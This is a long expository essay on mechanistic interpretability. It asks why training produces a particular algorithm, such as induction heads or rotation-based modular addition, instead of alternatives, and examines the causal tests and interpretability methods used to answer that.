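# Explaining why training gives a neural network one algorithm rather than another, and what interpretability tools can contribute

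## Two learned algorithms and the question of where they came from

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that nobody chose by hand. People write the program's outline and a procedure that adjusts the numbers, using a set of examples, until the outputs are good. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Mechanistic interpretability is the field that examines a network's internal computation and tries to describe, in human terms, the algorithm it carries out. Researchers have done this in convincing detail for some small networks, but far less work explains why training produced that algorithm when another would have fitted the same examples.

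### What training does

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. The network takes an input as a list of values, multiplies and adds those values using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over several layers to produce an output. The values it computes along the way are called activations. They vary with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

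The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving each weight a small amount in the direction that reduces it. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size (the learning rate), each update is θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ).

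A network with two weights is enough to show how this works. Suppose the network outputs (u + v) × x and is trained on one example, with input 2 and correct output 6, using squared error as the loss. If the weights start at u = 1 and v = 0, the output is 2, the loss is 16, and the gradient is −16 for both weights. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, both weights rise by 0.8, the output becomes 5.2 and the loss falls to 0.64. Further steps bring the weights ever closer to u = 2 and v = 1, where the loss is zero. If they start at u = 0 and v = 1 instead, the same updates lead towards u = 1 and v = 2, where the loss is also zero. Any two weights that sum to 3 fit the training example, and the starting weights determine which of these solutions training approaches.

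Real networks start from random weights. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, usually including the order of the training examples, so two runs with different seeds start in different places. Researchers often save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list the ingredients of training as architecture, data, objective and learning rule (starting weights included). They stress that nothing in the process is hidden, because an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient. They argue that training is hard to understand because the ingredients interact nonlinearly in a very large number of dimensions.

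Both algorithms below come from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols) and keeps a list of values for each position, and every layer adds its results to those values. Components called attention heads move information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates a head's work into choosing where to read from and determining what to carry over. To choose where to read from, the head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at each position it can look back to, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query.

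### The induction head

Suppose a language model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and must predict the next word. "Sat" is a good guess, because it followed "cat" last time. An induction head makes this guess by a general rule: if the text contains A B and later A again, predict B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism as two attention heads in different layers working together.

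1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of "sat" now holds a record that "cat" came just before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query at the final "cat". The query matches any position whose preceding token was "cat", and the position of "sat" fits.
3. The induction head attends there, reads off "sat", and raises the score (the logit) of "sat" as the next token.

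Because the keys describe each token's predecessor, a query for "cat" matches "sat", the token that followed the earlier "cat" and the one to predict now. The earlier "cat" itself does not match, since its predecessor was "The". The construction needs two layers because without a previous-token head in the earlier layer, the position of "sat" would hold no record of what came before it, and a query for "cat" could match only "cat" itself.

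Elhage and colleagues studied very small attention-only transformers. A one-layer network of this kind amounts to a set of tables of how often one token follows another and how an earlier token A changes the chance that token C follows token B. In two-layer networks they found induction heads, which they tested on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Tables of ordinary word statistics don't help on such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy. Olsson and colleagues used the same kind of test to define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score.

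The pattern also matters in much larger models, although the evidence is less complete. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested this in Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, by blocking each token from attending to tokens that had directly followed earlier tokens of the same category as itself. Doing this in 1% of the induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing those heads outright. The result ties the heads' usefulness to this attention pattern, but it does not give the full account of the weights that Elhage and colleagues could give for two layers.

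### Addition by rotation

Addition modulo p wraps round at p, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. It can be done geometrically by placing the numbers evenly around a circle and adding their angles. With the numbers 0 to 11, the spacing is 30°, so 9 + 5 becomes 270° + 150° = 420°. That is one full turn plus 60°, which is the angle for 2, the remainder when 14 is divided by 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a one-layer transformer doing this for p = 113. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, the coordinates of a point on the circle, and combines two angles with the school identities:

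cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

In the clock example, 9 has cosine 0 and sine −1, while 5 has cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which puts it at 60°. The network then scores every candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between the sum and c. The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87. The answer opposite 2 on the circle, 8, scores −1.

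A margin of 0.13 is small, and it shrinks as p grows. On a circle of 113 numbers, the neighbours would score 0.998. Using several circles with different spacings widens the margin. On circle k, the number n sits at k × n × 360°/p. On a second circle for the clock, with k = 5, consecutive numbers lie 150° apart. Summing the scores from both circles gives the right answer 2, its neighbours 0, and no wrong answer more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and its neighbours about −2.

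A lookup table is a much cruder way to do the same job. The training data held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, so a table with roughly 3,830 rows, one for each training pair, gives the same correct answers on those pairs as the rotation algorithm. It has no answers for the remaining pairs. For example, a table with a row for 9 + 5 but none for 5 + 9 can't answer the second sum, while the rotation algorithm returns 2 for both.

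Early in training, the network of Nanda and colleagues answered all its training pairs correctly but did poorly on unseen pairs, as a memorized table would. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

### Identification and origin

Two questions are easy to confuse here. The identification question is which algorithm this network runs. The origin question is why training produced this algorithm rather than a stated alternative.

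Suppose we have established that the finished network runs the rotation algorithm. We still have to explain why training produced it rather than the table. Both get the training pairs right, so accuracy on those pairs cannot explain why training favoured rotation. Rotation also gets the unseen pairs right, which is a good reason for a person to prefer it, but this cannot explain the outcome of training, because the unseen pairs never entered the loss and so never affected an update. The explanation must lie in the architecture, the learning rule, the starting weights, or the training pairs themselves, and a complete description of the finished algorithm is not enough to identify which of these mattered.

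The alternative algorithm can also be a good one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that small changes to the settings or the starting weights could produce a different algorithm from the same training set. They call the rotation algorithm the Clock and the other one the Pizza. The Pizza algorithm averages the two numbers' points on the circle, and the line through the centre on which the midpoint lies gives the answer. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint for 9 and 5 lies at 210°, halfway to the centre. The midpoint for 1 and 1 lies at 30°, on the same line, and so does every other midpoint for a pair that adds to 2 (apart from pairs directly opposite each other, whose midpoint is the centre itself). Networks of both kinds can do well on unseen pairs, so correctness on those pairs does not distinguish the two algorithms,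 even in principle.

Networks trained on other tasks can also behave the same way while differing internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. It then looked for the smallest set of internal units in each network that carried the task variable to a fixed standard. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four, so a network's circuit can't be inferred from its accuracy alone. This is weaker evidence than the Clock and the Pizza that training can produce different algorithms, because circuits of different sizes could still implement the same one.

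Whether two networks run the same algorithm can depend on how finely we describe it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents evidence that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. If that is right, the two kinds of network run one algorithm at an abstract level and two at a more detailed one. We can then ask why training produced the Clock rather than the Pizza only at the detailed level, but we can ask at both levels why it produced either of them rather than a lookup table.

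### The complaint about finished networks

Researchers described this gap before anyone had reverse-engineered either algorithm. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. People understand the code well enough to teach it to students, but nobody could say how the trained network told a cat from a dog, even though every weight could be inspected exactly. They suspected that no short description exists for tasks that draw on a complicated world. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but no short set of rules is known for playing Go well. They advised neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

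The two algorithms above give reason for less pessimism, at least about simple tasks, where Lillicrap and Kording themselves expected compact models to be possible. But modular addition also shows a weakness in the advice, because understanding how a network is trained does not explain why training produces a particular algorithm. The training code for that task is short and completely understood, yet reading it does not reveal whether a network will end up with the Clock, the Pizza or a table.

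The best-known name for this complaint comes from *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient by Naomi Saphra, a researcher on language models. She argued that methods that examine only a network's final state, and ignore how it got there, invite just-so stories, because a structure that looks essential may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. In a Quanta Magazine interview two years later, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she gave the example of neurons in image-classifying networks that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Performance improved when experimenters stopped these neurons from forming during training, even though they look like the basis of the network's skill.

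Saphra thinks interpretability work neglects a model's training history, and she suggests simply running the same analysis on several checkpoints. She concedes that causal claims need interventions as well as observation, and that some simple claims about what a neuron responds to don't need history. She also told Quanta Magazine that this is often impractical because companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and it is even rarer to have more than one training run of a large model to compare.

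In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call for a theory of training rather than just a history of it. They write that most mechanistic interpretability still describes which computations a model performs without explaining why they developed, and that it often relies on one model at one checkpoint. They propose three signs of progress towards a theory: predicting a property before the run ends, changing a run that is heading the wrong way, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the desired property. They call these only signs. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a working recipe by brute-force search, without being able to explain the result. Their main success story is induction heads, because researchers have traced the link between these heads and in-context learning (using information in the input without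 changing the weights) through training and across different settings.

Simon and colleagues think the missing piece is mathematical. They want a "learning mechanics" that starts from the equations of training and makes quantitative predictions, and they say one way it could help interpretability is by explaining how and why mechanisms form. But the theory they see emerging mostly describes coarse, aggregate quantities, and they expect it to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning without help. Interpretability researchers would have to identify what needs explaining, such as a rotation or an induction head. It is still unclear whether a theory of aggregates can explain why a particular network learned a particular algorithm, and the most developed attempts so far concern small tasks like modular addition.

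## Stating the question so that a cause can answer it

The question "Why did the network learn the rotation algorithm?" has no definite answer until we say what the network might have learned instead. A fact that answers it for someone who expected a lookup table may be useless to someone who expected the Pizza algorithm. Once we name the alternative, we can ask what would have to change in training for the network to learn that instead, and test the answer with an experiment.

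The philosopher Stefan Buijsman has proposed something similar for explaining an AI system's individual outputs. According to Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, he suggests comparing the actual output with one the system could have given, and looking for a pattern that holds across a range of "what if things had been different" cases. Buijsman varies the input to a finished system, but to answer the origin question we have to vary the training.

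### Rather than what?

The regularity of the training data is one reason a network learns the rotation algorithm rather than a lookup table. If we replaced the correct sums in the data with random answers, rotation would get only about 1 training pair in 113 right, while a table could still fit them all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) likewise remark in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that models trained on randomized data may memorize but never learn to generalize. But the regularity of the data can't explain why a network learned the Clock rather than the Pizza, because both algorithms exploit it. Zhong and colleagues found that the settings and the starting weights affected which of those two a network learned.

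We can also ask why a network learned any algorithm for the task rather than none. For induction heads, part of the answer is architecture, since the construction needs more than one layer. For modular addition, a network with no algorithm would have to guess among 113 answers, and the high loss from guessing explains much of why training did not stop there.

Timing is a separate question. For example, we might ask why the network that Nanda and colleagues trained took about 10,000 passes through the data to grok rather than 1,000. Anything that speeds up or slows down training could be a cause, even if it doesn't affect which algorithm the network ends up with.

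An algorithm can also appear and then fade. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2023 result that in-context learning can be limited to an early stage of training, and a 2025 result that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorize the task in their weights. What caused the induction heads to form in such a model does not explain why the model later relied on them less.

The contrast also has to be at a level of detail where there is something stable to explain. Biderman and colleagues describe a comparison across checkpoints and model sizes in which the high-level mechanisms stayed consistent while the neurons involved kept changing. The question of why a network has a circuit for a task at all could have an answer that carries over to other networks, but the only explanation for why neuron 347 plays a given role rather than neuron 348 may be the random starting weights.

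### Changing one thing at a time

The candidate causes are the parts of the training setup: the data, the order in which the network receives them, the architecture, the starting weights, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, including its learning rate) and regularization. Regularization is anything added to training to favor some solutions over others, usually simpler ones. The most common form is weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

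The network with two weights from the previous section is simple enough for us to calculate what each change would do. Its output is (u + v) × x, and it must turn an input of 2 into 6. The gradient of the loss is 8(u + v − 3) for both weights, so every update moves u and v by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. Training therefore ends at

u = (3 + u₀ − v₀) / 2,  v = (3 − u₀ + v₀) / 2

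where u₀ and v₀ are the starting weights. From u = 1 and v = 0 it ends at u = 2 and v = 1.

If we lower the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.02, training ends in the same place, but it takes 10 updates instead of 3 to bring the loss below 0.01. The learning rate therefore affects when the network fits the example but not which solution it finds, as long as the rate isn't so large that training fails. Swapping the starting weights changes the solution but not the timing.

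If we now add weight decay, as a penalty of 0.01 × (u² + v²), the network still gets close to u = 2 and v = 1 within three updates at the original learning rate. But each update now shrinks the difference between the weights by 0.1%, so the difference halves about every 700 updates and both weights drift towards 1.5. Weight decay is a cause of the network leaving the first solution, although it had almost no effect on the network reaching it.

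| Starting weights | Final weights, no weight decay | Final weights, with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 0 | u = 2, v = 1 | both about 1.5 |
| u = 0, v = 1 | u = 1, v = 2 | both about 1.5 |
| u = 0.5, v = 0.5 | both 1.5 | both about 1.5 |

These calculations apply the interventionist test for causes, developed in large part by the philosopher James Woodward. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if changing X, and nothing else that matters to Y, would change Y. *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so the reading predicts the storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(storm | reading = low) differs from P(storm), while P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm). The "do" means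 that someone set the reading instead of observing it. Similarly, a measurement taken early in training may reliably precede an algorithm without helping to produce it.

Woodward's version puts four conditions on an intervention, and each of them rules out a mistake that is easy to make with neural networks.

1. The intervention alone must fix the value of X. If we want to test a learning rate, we have to set it and keep it there, without letting some automatic rule readjust it.
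2. The intervention must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as a placebo effect does in a drug trial. Changing the seed often changes both the starting weights and the data order, so a different outcome doesn't show that the starting weights were responsible.
3. Nothing that affects Y by another route may decide whether the intervention happens. If researchers give stronger weight decay to their larger networks, a comparison of those networks can't separate decay from size.
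4. The other causes of Y must keep their values. Doubling the training data while keeping the number of passes fixed usually doubles the number of updates too, and the extra updates might be what mattered.

An absence can pass this test. The encyclopedia's example is a gardener whose failure to water a plant causes it to die. Similarly, the lack of weight decay is a cause of the small network staying at u = 2 and v = 1.

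### One run or a kind of run

Evidence for a claim about one run, such as "the starting weights led this network to the Clock", may not support a claim about a kind of run, such as "networks of this design tend to learn the Clock", and vice versa. In an invented example, 80 out of 100 runs reach the Clock under one setting and 30 out of 100 under another, so the first setting raises the chance of the Clock by about 50 percentage points. But some runs would have reached the Clock under either setting, and we can't tell which ones from the two percentages. To learn about a particular run, we have to repeat it with the same seed and change only the setting.

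For some factors, the question is hard even to pose about a single run. If we double the number of neurons in a network, the original starting weights cover only part of it, and we have to choose the rest. We could choose them in many ways, so there is no unique wider version of the run to compare with the original. We can still ask how often wide and narrow networks learn the Clock algorithm.

Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers often make this choice without noticing. Averaging over seeds already treats the differences between them as noise. Their example is data attribution, the search for the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate the effect an example would have if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, while others estimate its effect in the actual run. Data seen late in training have more influence, so an example that came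 last in the actual run may have a large effect on that model but a much smaller average effect over reshuffled runs. Biderman and colleagues say that papers commonly confuse these two effects.

### How a mechanism works and how it arose

Philosophers distinguished the identification question from the origin question long before anyone asked either about neural networks. As Campaner (2013) explains in *Mechanistic and Neo-mechanistic Accounts of Causation*, the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon separated etiological from constitutive explanation. An etiological explanation describes the past processes and interactions that led to an event, while a constitutive explanation accounts for the event's character by describing its internal mechanism.

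Most mechanistic interpretability is constitutive in Salmon's sense. In Rabiza's account, researchers break a network into parts, find out what each part does, and put the parts back together in a model. One of his cases shows how much of this can succeed without addressing the origin question. Researchers at OpenAI studied the circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image-classifying network, and then set the weights of a blank network by hand to reproduce it. The handmade curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones. Roughly the same constitutive explanation therefore applies to both circuits, even though only one came from training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of the field similarly requires a mechanistic explanation to follow the causal chain through the model from cause to effect. That chain starts at the input, after training has finished.

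The philosopher of mind Fred Dretske drew a related distinction between triggering and structuring causes. In his example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004), moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes. When a language model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and predicts "sat", the text is the triggering cause, and the weights that form the induction head are among the structuring causes. The origin question is about what came earlier and gave those weights their structure. In biology, Ernst Mayr and Niko Tinbergen likewise separated how a trait works from how it arose.

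These distinctions keep us from offering a circuit diagram as an answer to the origin question, but we still need a contrast and a test to identify which part of the training history made the difference.

### "Because it lowered the loss"

A natural answer to the origin question is that the network learned an algorithm because the algorithm lowered the loss. This can be read as a causal explanation, although it sounds like an appeal to purpose, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude from mechanistic explanation. Campaner describes the philosopher Larry Wright's account of functional explanation, in which a feature exists now because its presence in the past had a certain consequence. Gradient descent can work like this. If strengthening a half-formed circuit would lower the loss, the next update tends to strengthen it.

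The Clock, the Pizza and the lookup table all lower the loss, so lowering the loss can't explain why training produced one of them rather than another. A statement can't explain why an alternative didn't happen if it would have been just as true had the alternative happened.

It may not even be true of everything in the finished network. Biderman and colleagues cite work that traced the harmful class-selective neurons in Saphra's example to early training. These neurons may have lowered the loss then, but that would not explain why they remained.

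A more exact version of the answer sometimes works. With weight decay, training lowers the loss plus the penalty, and the penalty is 0.05 at u = 2, v = 1 but only 0.045 when both weights are 1.5. This explains why the network ends up near the second solution rather than the first, because it identifies a quantity that differs between them. Someone who says that training produced rotation rather than the table because rotation was "simpler" or "more efficient" likewise needs a quantity we can measure for both algorithms and evidence that training responds to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are wary of such quantities. They class a 2023 account by Varma and colleagues, which relies on a hypothesized efficiency of circuits, as an explanation that may be useful without describing real parts of the network.

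### When several factors act together

All the ingredients of training act at once, so no fixed percentage of the outcome belongs to any one of them, just as no fixed percentage of a rectangle's area belongs to its width. In the small network, for example, swapping the starting weights changes the final value of u by 1 without weight decay but doesn't change it with weight decay.

But the interventionist test doesn't need shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the effect of changing X from x′ to x as a difference, with the other causes held at stated background values B:

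effect = Y(do X = x, B) − Y(do X = x′, B)

A change's effect can depend on other conditions and still have a definite value once those conditions are fixed. We can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width, but making a 3 cm high rectangle 1 cm wider adds exactly 3 cm². A good causal claim about training therefore includes those conditions, as in "without weight decay, the starting weights determine which of these two solutions the network learns".

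Changing one factor at a time can miss causes when either factor alone is enough to produce the result. In the last row of the table, the network starts with equal weights, trains with weight decay, and finishes with equal weights. It still finishes with equal weights if the decay is removed, or if the decay is kept and the starting weights are changed to 1 and 0. Someone who ran only these two tests would conclude that neither factor matters, although changing both together gives u = 2 and v = 1. The remedy is to repeat each test against more than one background.

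### How good is the account?

We can rank accounts of why a network learned an algorithm from weakest to strongest. The weakest only describe what happened, for example that the network behaved like a lookup table for thousands of passes and then generalized. The next three levels are the signs of progress that Biderman and colleagues propose: prediction, intervention and design. Each level requires everything the previous one did and more.

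Ideally, researchers would predict which algorithm a network will learn from the training setup alone, before the run begins. They can already predict a language model's overall loss this way, using scaling laws that relate loss to model size and computing power. For modular addition, they would have to predict whether a given network will learn the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

Biderman and colleagues treat intervention as a way to rescue a training run that is going wrong. To judge an explanation, it is more useful to change the factor it names and check whether the outcome changes as predicted. An explanation can predict well and still fail this test if that factor only correlates with the outcome, as a barometer reading does with the weather.

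Design is the hardest of the three. Biderman and colleagues give the example of wanting an image generator to depict women in each profession in the proportion given by US labour statistics. Matching the proportion of women in the training images to the target does not achieve this, and they know of no training method that does.

Biderman and colleagues regard these abilities as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and the small network shows how they can fall short. Someone could train it from hundreds of starting points, plot the results and discover that the final u is always (3 + u₀ − v₀)/2. They could then predict any run, and even design one to finish at u = 2.5 by starting from u = 2 and v = 0, without knowing why the formula holds. It holds because the two gradients are always equal. Knowing this, we can also predict that the formula will fail under weight decay, which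 pulls harder on the larger weight, whereas someone who had only the plot would find out when their predictions started to go wrong.

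## Establishing which algorithm the finished network runs, and what that leaves unexplained

Before we explain why training produced the rotation algorithm, we have to establish that the network runs it. If we mistake a Pizza network for a Clock network, we will try to explain an outcome that didn't occur. Researchers check such claims mainly by probing, ablation, activation patching and causal abstraction, each of which can give a convincing but wrong result. Even a correct result describes only the finished network, not the training process that produced it.

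### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, while keeping the network's weights fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the activations contain information about the property in a form the probe can extract.

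A probe's high accuracy may also show only that the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this in probes that predicted parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They added a control task in which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

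| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well in the first column, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

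Low selectivity is a warning sign, but it can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the measure's assumption that random labels leave nothing in the activations for a probe to exploit.

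A control also has to block the shortcut that a probe could actually use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

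No control task can show that the network uses the information a probe finds. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access. Even when the network does use the information, we may not be able to tell which algorithm produced it. A network that adds by rotation and one that uses a lookup table must both contain the sum in some form just before the output, so finding it there with a probe doesn't distinguish between them. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the network.

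### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero, and measures how much the network's performance falls. If the fall is large, researchers usually conclude that the network needs the component. They often apply the same reasoning to probes. If h is the list of activations and w is the direction that a linear probe reads (scaled to length 1), they replace h with

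h′ = h − (h · w)w

and treat the resulting fall as a measure of how much the network depends on the information.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026, preprint) shows that this procedure often fails to remove the information. Jiang worked mostly with small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe matched the old one's 100% accuracy in one network, and in another the accuracy went from 98.7% to 98.8%.

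In Jiang's example, a network stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). Performance then collapses if later layers read the first copy, even though y is still available, but doesn't change if they read the second, even though the network needs y. The change in performance therefore doesn't show whether the network needs the information. Training another probe after the ablation would reveal the problem, because it could recover y from the second copy.

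A better test is to keep training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beats chance. Because removing enough directions of any kind harms a network, the damage is then compared with that from removing the same number of random directions. Jiang found that this procedure reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89% in two pretrained models, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Removing a single direction had lowered it by only 0.02% in one case, a pretrained model tracking whether a count was odd or even. Jiang acknowledges that the procedure still covers only information that a linear probe can read.

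Whole components can be redundant in the same way. Suppose either of two attention heads can raise the right answer's score enough for the network to predict it. Removing either head alone leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing both makes it wrong. Induction heads can be redundant in this way. As with training factors that are each enough on their own, the remedy is to repeat each ablation with other candidate components already removed. If removing components together has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, the single ablations understated their contribution.

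### Activation patching

To patch activations, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. They then measure how far the output moves. Barez and colleagues express this as a fraction:

recovery = (M(patched) − M(base)) / (M(source) − M(base))

The base is the input being altered, the source is the input that supplies the activations, and M is some score for the output.

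In an invented example, the base input is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and the source input is "The cat ran on the mat. The cat". Let M be the score of "ran" minus the score of "sat", and suppose it is −4 for the base and 4 for the source. If copying one induction head's output at the last word from the source run into the base run raises M from −4 to 2, the patch recovers 6/8 of the difference, or 75%. We can conclude that much of the information about which verb came earlier passes through that head at that position. We can't learn from this patch how the model handles what the two inputs have in common, such as whatever makes it expect a verb.

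Researchers also test whether a circuit is sufficient by replacing all activations outside it with activations from a different input and checking whether the behaviour persists. Circuits rarely pass every test at once. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour, and that parts of the network outside it may handle unusual cases.

Patching can also put the network into a state that no input would produce. For example, a network might have two units that compare inputs a and b. One outputs a − b if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same with b − a. No input can make both units positive. But if we copy the first unit's output from a run where a is larger into a run where b is larger, both are positive. The network's behavior from then on may have little to do with how it normally works. We can check for this problem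 by comparing the patched state with the states that ordinary inputs produce.

Jiang describes a related 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues, who found that a patch can change the output as if it had changed a particular feature, when it actually works through a normally dormant pathway. According to Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation based on such a patch still lets people predict and manipulate the network. That may be enough for controlling a model, but it doesn't explain why training produced the algorithm, because a pathway that stays inactive on the training data can't be how the network came to fit that data.

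### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests a complete hypothesis about the algorithm. Researchers write the algorithm down as a set of variables, say which activations correspond to each variable, and check whether swapping values has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task from psychology. Given two pairs of objects, the network must answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm computes B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches), then compares them. A simplified version of the network that they built by hand, with inputs of 0 or 1, is

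H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄),  H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

output = |(H₁ + H₂) − (H₃ + H₄)|

where ReLU(n) is n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 means "yes". Our hypothesis is that H₁ and H₂ together correspond to B₁, with both at 0 when the first pair matches.

In the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". We then replace the value of B₁ with its value from a source input whose first pair is (0, 1). In the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should become "yes". In the network, we copy H₁ = 0 and H₂ = 1 from the source. The output becomes |1 − 1| = 0, which also means "yes", so the hypothesis passes this test.

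Suppose we had claimed that H₁ alone corresponds to B₁. Copying H₁ = 0 would change nothing, and the network would still answer "no" where the algorithm answers "yes". Over all combinations of base and source inputs, the correct mapping agrees with the algorithm every time, and the mapping to H₁ alone agrees 66% of the time. Researchers call the rate of agreement interchange intervention accuracy. A wrong mapping can score well above the 50% we would get here by copying something irrelevant, so a middling score is weak evidence that a mapping is correct.

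Trained networks seldom represent a variable in its own separate set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of neurons in a network that had learned the task. They found a match only after rotating the space of activations, so that each variable corresponded to a direction instead of a neuron. They used gradient descent to find the rotation, so the mapping was itself trained.

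A high score shows that the network's internal causes and effects match the algorithm's for the swaps that researchers tried. This is better evidence than the other methods give, because it covers the intermediate steps and how they combine. But another algorithm might also have scored high.

### When several algorithms pass

Méloux and colleagues investigated how often this happens, using networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it on XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. Many formulas compute XOR. For example, "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a" give the same answers by different steps.

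Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistently with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 interpretations of a single network. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the activations. They tried only two of the 56 formulas they had listed, and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each of the two.

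As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

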